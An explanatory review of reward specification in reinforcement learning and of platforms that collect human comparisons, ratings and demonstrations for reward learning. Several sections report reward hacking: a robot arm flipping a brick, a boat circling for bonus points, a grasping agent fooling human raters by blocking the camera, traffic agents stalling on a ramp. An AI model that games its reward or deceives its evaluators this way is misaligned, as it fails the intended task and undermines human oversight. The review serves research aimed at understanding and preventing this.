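# Studying reward specification for AI agents with tools that elicit human preferences, ratings and demonstrations

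## What a reward function is and how it can miss the intention

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a numerical score, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts toward whatever scores higher. Somebody has to choose the reward function, and the choice often goes wrong because the score is only a proxy for what the person wanted. Researchers study this problem partly with elicitation platforms, which are interactive tools in which people write a reward, compare or rate clips of behaviour, demonstrate a task or correct an agent's attempt. The researchers build a reward from these responses, then measure how far it departs from what those people intended.

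### The basic terms in a small grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy world named Hungry Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. The agent has 200 time steps, and on each it moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step.

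The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which consists of the square it is on and whether it is hungry or thirsty. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

Suppose the person wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. That is the intended objective. A reward function that fits it pays 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of those payments over a trajectory, and training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. Most methods also discount, so that later rewards count for less:

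G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives ten steps later keeps about 90% of its value. At γ = 0.5, it keeps about 0.1%, so an agent that must walk to the water before it can eat has almost nothing to gain from setting out.

Suppose the designer reasons that the agent has to drink before it can eat, and instead gives a reward of 1 for every step without thirst. The best policy under this specified reward is to walk to the water and drink until time runs out, which leaves the agent hungry for the entire run. Booth and colleagues removed rewards with this flaw before running their experiments.

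### The flipped brick

The mistake is harder to spot with a robot arm than in a grid of sixteen squares. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated arm that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick is stacked but also when it lies upside down on the table. The agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it.

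Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming, more commonly called reward hacking, for scoring highly on the specified reward while failing the intended objective. They blame the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. A weaker algorithm might never have found the flip, so the same faulty reward can do more damage as algorithms improve. They suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are easy to leave out until one has seen the flip.

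The experiment comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They mention the flip only briefly, as one of several surprises while designing a working reward, and attribute it to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. With another faulty reward, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

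### Three places where it can go wrong

Bad behaviour alone does not identify its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The person may state the objective wrongly, as with the brick. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such errors into three kinds, with examples from road traffic. A planner who wants to reduce both commute times and hard acceleration may give one of them too little weight. The planner may pick the wrong measure for the right idea, such as average speed instead of average commute time. Or the planner may measure the right thing over too small an area, such as highways only, and push congestion onto local streets.

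The system can also draw the wrong conclusion from a person's answer when the answer itself is fine. Any system that learns from people needs an assumption about why they answer as they do. Some people answer as if simply solving the task, while others answer in whatever way they think will teach the learner best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports Milli and Dragan's finding that a learner does worse when it wrongly assumes it is being taught than when it wrongly assumes the person is simply solving the task.

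Hand-written rewards can also be misread. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that a designer writes a reward with certain training scenarios in mind, and it may be right for those. When the agent later meets a new kind of terrain, it keeps maximising the same reward, even if it no longer fits. They propose treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and inferring the objective from that reward and the setting in which the designer wrote it.

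Krakovna and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent learning to grasp from human feedback moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that the person watching thought it had a grip. The system correctly interpreted feedback that was wrong, although the case looks like a misreading.

Finally, training may fail even with a sound reward. Popov and colleagues also tried the simplest reward for their task, which was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, so flipping a brick earned nothing. The agent learned nothing, because random arm movements almost never end in a stack. When the team started practice runs at points along the path of an already trained controller, every agent learned to stack within a million time steps with the same reward. Booth and colleagues found a related effect in Hungry Thirsty when they ranked candidate rewards by how well the resulting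 agents did the task. Changing the learning algorithm or its settings produced largely uncorrelated rankings.

When a reward is too hard to learn from, designers usually add smaller rewards along the way, which is called shaping. The reward that worked for Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it, plus amounts that rose as the distances shrank. But shaping is also a common source of misstated rewards. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The best policy was then to circle and hit the same blocks forever. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, treats this as the field's central trade-off, because rewards that are easy to learn from tend to depart from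 the intention, while those that match it can be too sparse to learn from.

### Ways of asking

Studies of elicitation differ first of all in what they ask people to do.

- Writing: the person sets the reward's numbers, or defines the end state that counts as success.
- Comparing: the person picks the better of two or more segments, which is fairly easy but yields little information per answer.
- Rating: the person gives a single segment a score, with no second clip to anchor the scale.
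- Demonstrating: the person performs the task, and so has to be able to.
- Correcting: the person improves on something the agent has just done.
- Instructing: the person explains in ordinary words what the agent should do or what it did wrong.

Unless the person writes the reward function directly, software has to derive it from their answers. Usually it trains a reward model, a neural network that learns from those answers to predict reward.

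### How researchers test for a gap

Researchers can't observe a person's intended objective directly, so every test needs a substitute for it. Experimenters often use a ground-truth reward, which they fix in advance and treat as the intention.

By Booth and colleagues' definition, a reward encodes the task if the best possible policy under it matches the best possible policy under the ground-truth reward. This test doesn't depend on how a training run turns out, so a mismatch points to a problem with the reward itself. The test requires computing the best policy, which is feasible in a small grid. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects the approach for tasks with long horizons and continuous states, where the computation is intractable.

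A cheaper test asks how well the specified reward correlates with the ground truth. Comparing the raw numbers would mislead, since doubling every reward changes all the numbers and none of the behaviour. Researchers therefore often compare rankings. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced, takes pairs of trajectories and checks whether the reward prefers the same one as a person does. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the formula:

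TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person's judgement agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's judgement. With eight agreements, two disagreements and no ties, the score is 0.6. Full agreement gives 1 and full disagreement gives −1. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) calls a reward function human-aligned if it respects a given preference ordering over trajectories, which corresponds to a score of 1.

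A ground-truth reward can replace the person in the formula. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) scores several reward-learning methods this way on simulated bodies, and the results vary a good deal by task. PEBBLE, an established method, scored 0.88 on a running cheetah but only 0.35 on a humanoid learning to stand.

A high coefficient does not guarantee that a reward is safe to optimise. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* favours the coefficient because it covers all the trajectories in a large and varied set, whereas a trained agent reveals only the ones that the reward ranks highest. But training searches for exactly those trajectories, so a single error among them can matter more than many errors among mediocre ones. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the faulty reward and the ground truth had a clear positive correlation.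 The correlation was also weaker on the behaviour of fully trained agents than on that of agents early in training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude from theory that a substitute reward has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, and that natural-looking simplifications often fail them.

The coefficient also needs data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether it could predict which trained racing agents would win later comparisons. Its predictions were well above chance only after about 100 preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* cautions that the score can mislead a designer if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

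The most direct test of a specified reward is to train an agent on it and then measure the agent's return under the ground-truth reward. Pan and colleagues did this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, epidemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, the ground-truth return fell as the agents became more capable. In the traffic setting, the faulty reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute.

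This test detects problems that correlation misses, but it doesn't show whether a low return comes from a bad reward or a failed training run. A high return may not be repeatable either, since a reward model trained alongside one agent can fail when used to train a new agent from scratch, as Kaufmann and colleagues note.

When there is no ground truth, or no reason to trust it, people can watch the trained agent and judge its behavior. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated whether agents had completed their tasks and whether they had done so naturally. Completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's own score at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on Assistax, which simulates care robots, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Nine agents earned at least 75% of HumanoidBench's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all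 nine unnatural. A scripted program that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. Two raters is a small number, but the hopping program's score doesn't depend on their judgment, and it shows that HumanoidBench's built-in reward, the kind experimenters often treat as ground truth, can be hacked.

Human judgement also has limits. The two raters agreed closely on completion (0.83) but much less on naturalness (0.54). Video can also hide problems such as excessive force. One care robot scored well at scratching an itch while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Some researchers now use a model to rate the videos. *RDA* (2026) has GPT-4.1 rate videos of each trained agent on a five-point scale, with 60 ratings per task. This saves labour, but the model still can't detect anything the video doesn't show.

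None of these tests measures how hard the person had to work to produce the reward. Many user studies measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA developed in the 1980s. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. A light workload is not evidence that the reward is good, so Muslimani and colleagues, for example, report workload alongside the trained agents' success rate.

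## How elicitation platforms are built

Elicitation platforms choose what to show a person, display it and convert the person's answer into a standard format that a reward model can learn from. They save researchers from rebuilding this software for every study. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for comparing different kinds of feedback (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes one for large teams of paid annotators, and *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which several people and several agents can interact.

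### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a researcher uses Uni-RLHF to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk. A sampler picks two segments of recorded movement, and the interface shows them side by side as short videos. The annotator chooses the left one, the right one or "equal".

The recordings usually consist of numbers, such as joint angles, so software has to turn them into videos. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) describes a newer platform that loads the recorded data into a copy of the simulator. If the simulator is deterministic, the software sets the starting state and replays the actions. Otherwise, a replay could turn out differently, so the software restores the recorded state for every frame.

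Annotators also get written instructions. Uni-RLHF tells them that the walking robot should move as far to the right as possible while using little energy, and that a robot that is about to fall or is walking on one leg is the worse choice even if it has travelled further. So the researchers still specify an objective, but they write it in prose for people. If they forget something important, the reward model will leave it out too, unless the annotators fill the gap with common sense.

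Next, a translator turns the choice into a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for the left segment, (0, 1) for the right and (0.5, 0.5) for equal. The platform stores these numbers with the two segments in a shared database, which lets many annotators work at once. The reward model trains on the stored records until its scores tend to agree with the annotators' choices.

The instructions allow "equal" both when the two robots do about equally well and when the annotator can't decide. Both cases produce (0.5, 0.5), so the distinction between them is lost.

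Finally, the platform logs the answers for analysis. RLHF-Blender's log can include the time of each answer, an anonymous user ID, comments and the person's stated uncertainty. Researchers can use such a log to check whether someone slowed down or became less consistent during a session.

### Choosing what people see

People can judge only a small fraction of an agent's behaviour, so the choice of segments matters. Uni-RLHF offers four ways to choose them:

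- Random: the sampler draws segments by chance.
- Disagreement: the platform trains several reward models on the same answers and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most. If three models put the chance that people will prefer the left segment at 90%, 50% and 10%, that pair comes before one on which all three say 80%.
- Schedule: the sampler favours recent behaviour, so that the questions keep up with an agent that is still learning.
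- Custom: the researcher supplies a rule.

Yuan and colleagues compared samplers by collecting 100 new comparisons with each. For disagreement sampling, they began with 20 random pairs, then twice retrained the reward models and added the 40 pairs on which the models disagreed most. They scored the resulting agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's. In a maze task, the agents scored 64 with disagreement sampling and 47 with random sampling. In a hopping task, the scores were 63 and 43. With a custom rule that picked the pairs whose outcomes were hardest for the models to predict, the agents scored 63 in the maze task but only 45 in the hopping task. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

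Disagreement sampling deliberately collects hard cases, so researchers can't use the answers alone to estimate how often the reward model is wrong overall. They also need a random sample.

RLHF-Blender can also sample clips at random or pick the ones its reward model predicts least accurately. It can show gradually better behaviour, to imitate the course of training, or switch methods partway through an experiment. Participants can also browse the recordings and choose what to comment on. Their choices are informative, because people may comment mainly on behaviour that strikes them as very good or very bad.

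### Collecting answers during or before training

In online collection, people answer questions while the agent learns. Earlier systems usually alternated between training and questions, which left the agent idle while people answered. Uni-RLHF puts segments in a queue that annotators work through while training continues. Yuan and colleagues used this method to teach the walking robot to do repeated front flips, a skill that is hard to write a good reward for. Every 10,000 steps, the sampler added 20 random pairs to the queue. After every 50 answers, the software retrained the reward model and recalculated the rewards for the stored behaviour. The robot learned the flips from 200 answers in total.

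In offline collection, people judge a fixed set of recordings. Metz and colleagues prefer this mode for RLHF-Blender because training an agent and a reward model during a session requires careful synchronisation. They suggest recording agents of different skill levels so that participants see both good and bad attempts.

Offline collection makes people easier to compare, since everyone can judge the same segments of agent behaviour. With online collection, each answer can change how the agent later behaves, so two participants may soon be judging different behaviour. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight participants rated a fixed set of segments offline, and the researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings. Training several models per person helps separate differences between people from differences between training runs.

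A fixed set of recordings contains only behaviour that some agent has already shown. If no recording shows a robot arm flipping a brick, annotators cannot mark that behaviour down. With online collection, annotators can judge the agent's new behaviour, provided the sampler selects it and they notice it.

### What RLHF-Blender stores

RLHF-Blender, by Metz and colleagues, accepts five types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptive feedback. People rate with a slider, compare episodes by dragging them into order, and correct by picking a moment in an episode and entering a better action. Descriptive feedback is about features of the situation instead of a whole piece of behaviour. For example, a person might brush over part of an image to mark it as important.

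Metz and colleagues classify these varied answers along six dimensions so that they can be stored in one format. One such answer is a correction in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows simple instructions. The agent makes an unnecessary turn, and the person replaces it with a step forward.

| Dimension | Possible values | This correction |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | State, segment, episode or all behaviour | One state |
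| Origin | Observed, or generated by the person | Observed state, new action |
| Relation | Single target, or several in relation | Single target |
| Level | Whole instances or features | Instance |
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe or none | Instruct |
| Expression | Explicit or implicit | Explicit |

The format itself is a small grammar, in which a vertical bar means "or":

```
Feedback    → ⟨target or set of targets, level, information, metadata⟩
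Target      → episode | state | segment | all
Level       → instance | feature
Information → evaluate | instruct | describe | none
Evaluate    → score
Instruct    → policy | action
Describe    → mask | state with annotation
Metadata    → timestamp, user ID, ...
```

If the turn came at step 12 of episode 48, the record would look like this:

```
⟨state 12 of episode 48, instance, instruct: move forward, {user 17, 14:03:22}⟩
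```

The grammar can represent four of the six dimensions. It has no symbol for whether the behaviour was observed or generated, or for whether the person expressed the feedback explicitly, so researchers who need these facts must add them to the metadata. The record also leaves out the person's reason. "Move forward" could mean that the turn wasted time or that it took the agent towards something it should avoid, and these two readings call for different rewards.

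### What Uni-RLHF stores

Uni-RLHF also has five types of feedback, but only some of them match RLHF-Blender's:

- Comparative: the person picks the better of two segments, as with the walking robot.
- Attribute: the person compares two segments separately on each of several named qualities. The record holds one pair of numbers per quality.
- Evaluative: the person puts a segment into one of a few classes, such as good, average or bad.
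- Visual: the person marks the objects that matter in an image. Software first draws boxes around everything it detects, and the person removes the irrelevant ones. The record holds the corners of the remaining boxes.
- Keypoint: the person marks the decisive moments, such as picking up a key and opening a door. The record holds their time steps.

Attribute feedback records a separate judgment for each attribute instead of one overall preference. For the walking robot, Yuan and colleagues used speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness". If the left robot is faster but the right one moves more like a person, the annotator records (1, 0) for speed and (0, 1) for humanness. In an ordinary comparison, the annotator would have to weigh the two privately and report only the result. Attribute feedback lets the researcher set the balance afterwards. To get a fast robot, Yuan and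 colleagues set the targets for speed and humanness to 1 and the other three to 0.5.

In Uni-RLHF, visual and keypoint feedback train software to predict the marked objects or moments, and the agent receives these predictions as extra input, not as a reward. This can help the agent learn, but it doesn't help a researcher check whether the reward is right. Uni-RLHF's list of feedback types leaves out demonstrations and corrections, so a researcher who wants to compare these with ratings would need RLHF-Blender or a similar tool.

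### SHARPIE's eight uses

RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF mostly collect one person's judgements of one agent. Aydın and colleagues wanted SHARPIE to cover richer exchanges, and they illustrate its range with eight use cases.

In reward annotation, a person watches an agent explore a maze and gives it frequent feedback, which supplements a sparse reward for solving the maze. Because the agent keeps moving while the person reacts, the software has to match each response to the action it refers to.

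In teaching, several people demonstrate to several agents how to spread out and cover a set of landmarks. In task specification, a person types goals and subgoals to an agent in Minecraft. Aydın and colleagues want to study how well people can express such goals, and how a person and an agent can come to understand them in the same way.

In utility elicitation, the agent learns before the person states a preference, which reverses the usual order. In a game about collecting undersea treasure, for example, the agent learns a set of policies that trade treasure against time spent under water. Within this set, called a Pareto front, collecting more treasure always takes longer. The person then picks one of the policies.

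Suppose one policy brings up treasure worth 10 in 5 minutes, and another brings up 30 in 20 minutes. If a person values each minute saved at c units of treasure, the two policies are worth 10 − 5c and 30 − 20c. Choosing the short trip implies that c is greater than 20/15, or about 1.33. The choice reveals something about the right reward without the person putting a number on a minute. The calculation assumes that every minute saved is worth the same, and a single choice gives only a lower limit for c.

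The remaining four uses have less to do with specifying rewards for one person:

- Exploration: a person designs mazes and selects promising policies.
- Action delegation: a person and an agent hand control back and forth.
- Human-AI teaming: people and agents cooperate in a game of chase.
- Shared decision support: the people living above and below a dam and the dam's operators look for a water policy that they can all accept.

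There may be no single intended objective to recover. With the dam, for example, less flooding upstream can mean more flooding downstream.

### Comparing what the tools can record

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and extends RLHF-Blender's six dimensions to nine. The three additions are engagement (whether people comment unprompted or answer a question), the size of the choice set (which can be two buttons or an unlimited range of movements), and exclusivity (whether the feedback is the only source of reward). The framework also classes a correction as relative, because the person improves on something the agent did, whereas RLHF-Blender's grammar can store a correction with a single target.

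Metz and colleagues then list seven qualities of good feedback and suggest ways to measure them.

| Quality | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | People can say what they mean | See which type of feedback they choose |
| Ease | Answers take little effort or time | Use workload questionnaires and response times |
| Definiteness | The uncertainty in an answer is known | Record people's confidence |
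| Context independence | Circumstances have little influence | Vary the interface and compare answers |
| Precision | The same question gets the same answer | Ask it again |
| Unbiasedness | Answers have no systematic error | Compare them with reference answers |
| Informativeness | Answers improve the reward model | See how far its uncertainty falls |

By these criteria, RLHF-Blender's design supports many kinds of research on feedback itself. Participants can choose between types of feedback, and the log can record timing and uncertainty. Metz and colleagues also propose repeating questions and mixing in episodes with a ground-truth reward.

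Uni-RLHF is designed more for reliable labels. The platform checks annotators against a small set of expert answers and discards labels that fall below an accuracy threshold. This check measures agreement with the experts, not precision, so an annotator who gave the same answers every time could still fail for having an unusual idea of good walking. That is acceptable if the experts' view is the intended objective, but it would defeat a study of what the annotators themselves want. Aydın and colleagues describe SHARPIE's logging only in general terms, which makes that platform hard to compare on these points.

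Bias is the hardest quality to measure. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate without reference answers, and that matters of taste may have no true reward.

Metz and colleagues also use the framework to predict that comparisons of observed behaviour will be the most consistent type of feedback, and that demonstrations will vary more because people have so many possible actions to choose from. They base these predictions on the literature, not on measurements of their own. A later simulation study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), formally defines several of the feedback types. It defines a correction as a change that improves a trajectory, so every correction also contains a comparison.

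### Which platforms people have tried

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that many studies of human teaching, including some of their own, had used partly trained agents in place of people, so it was unclear how well the results would carry over. To make studies with people easier, they released HIPPO Gym, which puts standard reinforcement learning environments on a web page where participants can demonstrate a task, give feedback, click on mistakes and change the playing speed. A researcher may need to edit only the server program that connects the page to the agent. Another early tool, APReL, is a library for choosing informative preference questions. Yuan and colleagues considered its labelling tools limited to low-dimensional tasks.

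RLHF-Blender was still a design with a prototype in 2023. Metz and colleagues wrote that they had not yet evaluated it fully or run a large user study, and that other researchers might find it needed substantial changes. The current documentation lists all five types of feedback as implemented, and the software now works with Atari games, robot arms and driving simulators, among others. These additions don't show how well people can use it.

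Uni-RLHF had the most human use at publication, with about 100 crowdworkers who had no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Yuan and colleagues tested only its comparative feedback at large scale and tried attribute and keypoint feedback in smaller experiments. Aydın and colleagues reported no participant study for SHARPIE and planned to build only some of its eight use cases at first.

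Newer work has added participants, though often for narrower purposes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users tested an interface for comparing many clips at once. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, 2025) presents a library for online experiments with people in reinforcement learning environments. Its three case studies concern human-like behaviour, cooperation and assistance, so they don't test the library as a way to elicit rewards.

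The paper on Themis describes tests with up to 1,000 scripted bots that logged in, played videos and submitted answers. The median response time at peak load was below 0.1 seconds, which is good evidence that the server can handle many users at once. The paper's conclusion refers to the bots as participants, so readers could easily mistake this technical test for a user study.

For the training experiments, Chouliaras and colleagues used a simulated labeller, a program that always preferred the segment with the higher game score, which served as the ground-truth reward. Agents trained on its answers did about as well as agents trained on the score itself, and sometimes better. So the software can recover a known reward from error-free answers, which is worth checking before recruiting participants.

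Themis can also show annotators explanations of the agent's behaviour, meant to help them judge it better. Chouliaras and colleagues found that the explanations lengthened the experiments without changing the results. But the simulated labeller's feedback depends only on the score, so this test could not have shown a benefit.

A platform's description can show what answers it accepts and what it stores or discards, but only studies with people can show how they use it. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which non-roboticists and roboticists taught a robot by keyboard differently enough to affect how well some algorithms performed. Metz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Koert and colleagues, in which 20 people taught a robot through several input channels. The robot's performance improved, but some kinds of feedback were not intuitive, and participants could become frustrated when the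 robot ignored them.

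## How a person's answer is turned into a reward

When an annotator prefers the left clip, the platform stores (1, 0). The pair records which clip the annotator preferred, but not the value of either clip. A reward model has to estimate those values. To do this, researchers usually assume that people tend to pick the clip with the higher return and make more mistakes when the returns are close.

### Every answer as a choice

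Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this assumption from comparisons to many other kinds of feedback. They treat any answer as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour by the agent. The probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / [the sum of exp(β × R) over all options]

R(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, and exp(x) is e to the power x. The number β is the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and when β is large, they pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average and are otherwise as random as possible. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

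In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, and each clip stands for itself. With returns R₁ and R₂, the formula becomes

P(first clip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two clips have returns of 3 and 2, the person prefers the first clip with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities, because the model uses only the difference between the returns.

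Jeon and colleagues assume that a person giving a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have performed, even though nobody lists these options for them. Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, with returns of 3, 2 and 0. At β = 1, the person demonstrates the best one with probability 0.71, the second with 0.26 and the worst with 0.04. A single demonstration is therefore evidence that the chosen trajectory has a higher return than each of the others.

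A correction takes more work, because a push on a robot's arm must first be converted into a trajectory. The software keeps the start and end of the planned trajectory fixed, moves the point where the person pushed, and bends the rest smoothly to fit. The options are all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reading, in which the corrected trajectory is preferred to the original in an ordinary comparison. This is easier to compute, but it ignores that the person could have pushed further and didn't.

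The same approach covers less obvious signals. Switching a robot off is treated as a preference for the robot standing still from then on over completing its current trajectory. Taking praise and punishment literally can mislead. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people judged a robot against what they expected of it, so the researchers treat a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one.

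Jeon and colleagues warn that leaving the set of options unstated is risky, because the software may assume the wrong set. Suppose a person steers a robot with a joystick that can't make tight turns. If the software counts a route with tight turns among the person's options, it will infer that the person dislikes that route.

Under the formula, each answer changes the probability of each candidate reward. Suppose two candidates, A and B, start out equally likely. Under A the chosen clip has a return 1 higher than the other clip's, and under B it is 1 lower. At β = 1, one answer raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, and a second such answer raises it to 88%. At β = 5, one answer raises it to 99%. Software that assumes too high a β will therefore change its reward estimate too much after an accidental answer.

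### Training a reward model

A neural network can represent far too many rewards to keep a probability for each. Training instead looks for one reward that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. The network predicts a reward for every step of both clips, the software adds up the predictions for each clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two totals into a probability. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

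loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(first clip) + μ₂ log P(second clip)]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and (μ₁, μ₂) is the pair of numbers in the database. If the network predicts totals of 3 and 2 at β = 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the person chose the first clip and 1.31 when they chose the second. Training changes the network's predictions more in the second case. An answer of "equal", stored as (0.5, 0.5), moves the two totals closer together.

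Multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising β from 1 to 5. Comparisons alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers often leave β at 1 and let the network learn the scale. The value of β matters more when they combine several kinds of feedback, and some user studies have tried to measure it.

People may not have consistent scores in their heads. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training then finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

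Suppose 70% of answers prefer clip A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores can produce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which hides the strong preferences in the answers. If A and B appear together much more often than the other pairs, the model fits that pair better and the others worse. The sampler that chooses the clips therefore influences which scores the reward model learns.

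According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, such cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. The review also covers disagreement between annotators. If half of them always choose the faster robot and half always choose the more natural one, the totals are the same as if everyone were indifferent. The review cites a proof that such groups can't be identified from pairwise answers and that rankings of at least three options are necessary.

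Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model fits exactly if the winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate sources. An outcome's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. An outcome that makes up 20% of the winners and 5% of the losers gets log 4, or about 1.39. A researcher can guarantee an exact fit by drawing the winners from a "good" generator and the losers from a "bad" one, but that fit reflects how the data was built and is not evidence that people judge by scores.

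### Return or regret

The calculation so far adds up only the rewards inside a clip, a sum known as the partial return. People watching a clip may also care about the situation at its start and at its end. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, therefore propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

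regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V(s) is the highest return the agent could still get from state s onward.

A robot starts five squares from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step, so V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal and ends two squares away. The partial return is −3 and V(end) is −2, so the regret is −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0. In the other clip it takes three steps away from the goal and ends eight squares away. The partial return is again −3, but V(end) is −8, so the regret is −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6.

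If people judge by partial return, they should choose between these clips at random, but if they judge by regret, they should choose the one with less regret with probability 0.998 at β = 1. Most people would surely choose the robot that is approaching its goal.

The two accounts can even favour opposite clips. In one example from Knox and colleagues, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes the same kind of crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the only penalty in either clip is for the scrape.

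Partial return and regret also differ in how they account for luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, even though buying the ticket was a bad bet. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues define an action's regret by its average result, so a lucky win doesn't lower it. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

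To find out which account fits better, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

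The regret model predicted people's answers better than the partial return model. Its average loss on answers held back from fitting was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. But neither model was close to predicting individual answers. The regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the answer a person chose, and the partial return model assigned roughly 54%.

With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. Knox and colleagues had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which had done worse than random driving without them. These results come from one small task in which the researchers told participants what everything was worth, so they're weaker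 evidence about tasks where people bring their own objectives.

Regret assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, which is harder for novices. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to see from most squares, so their test didn't favour regret on this point. Regret also takes more computation, because V depends on the reward that the software is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated V from a set of policies that they had prepared in advance.

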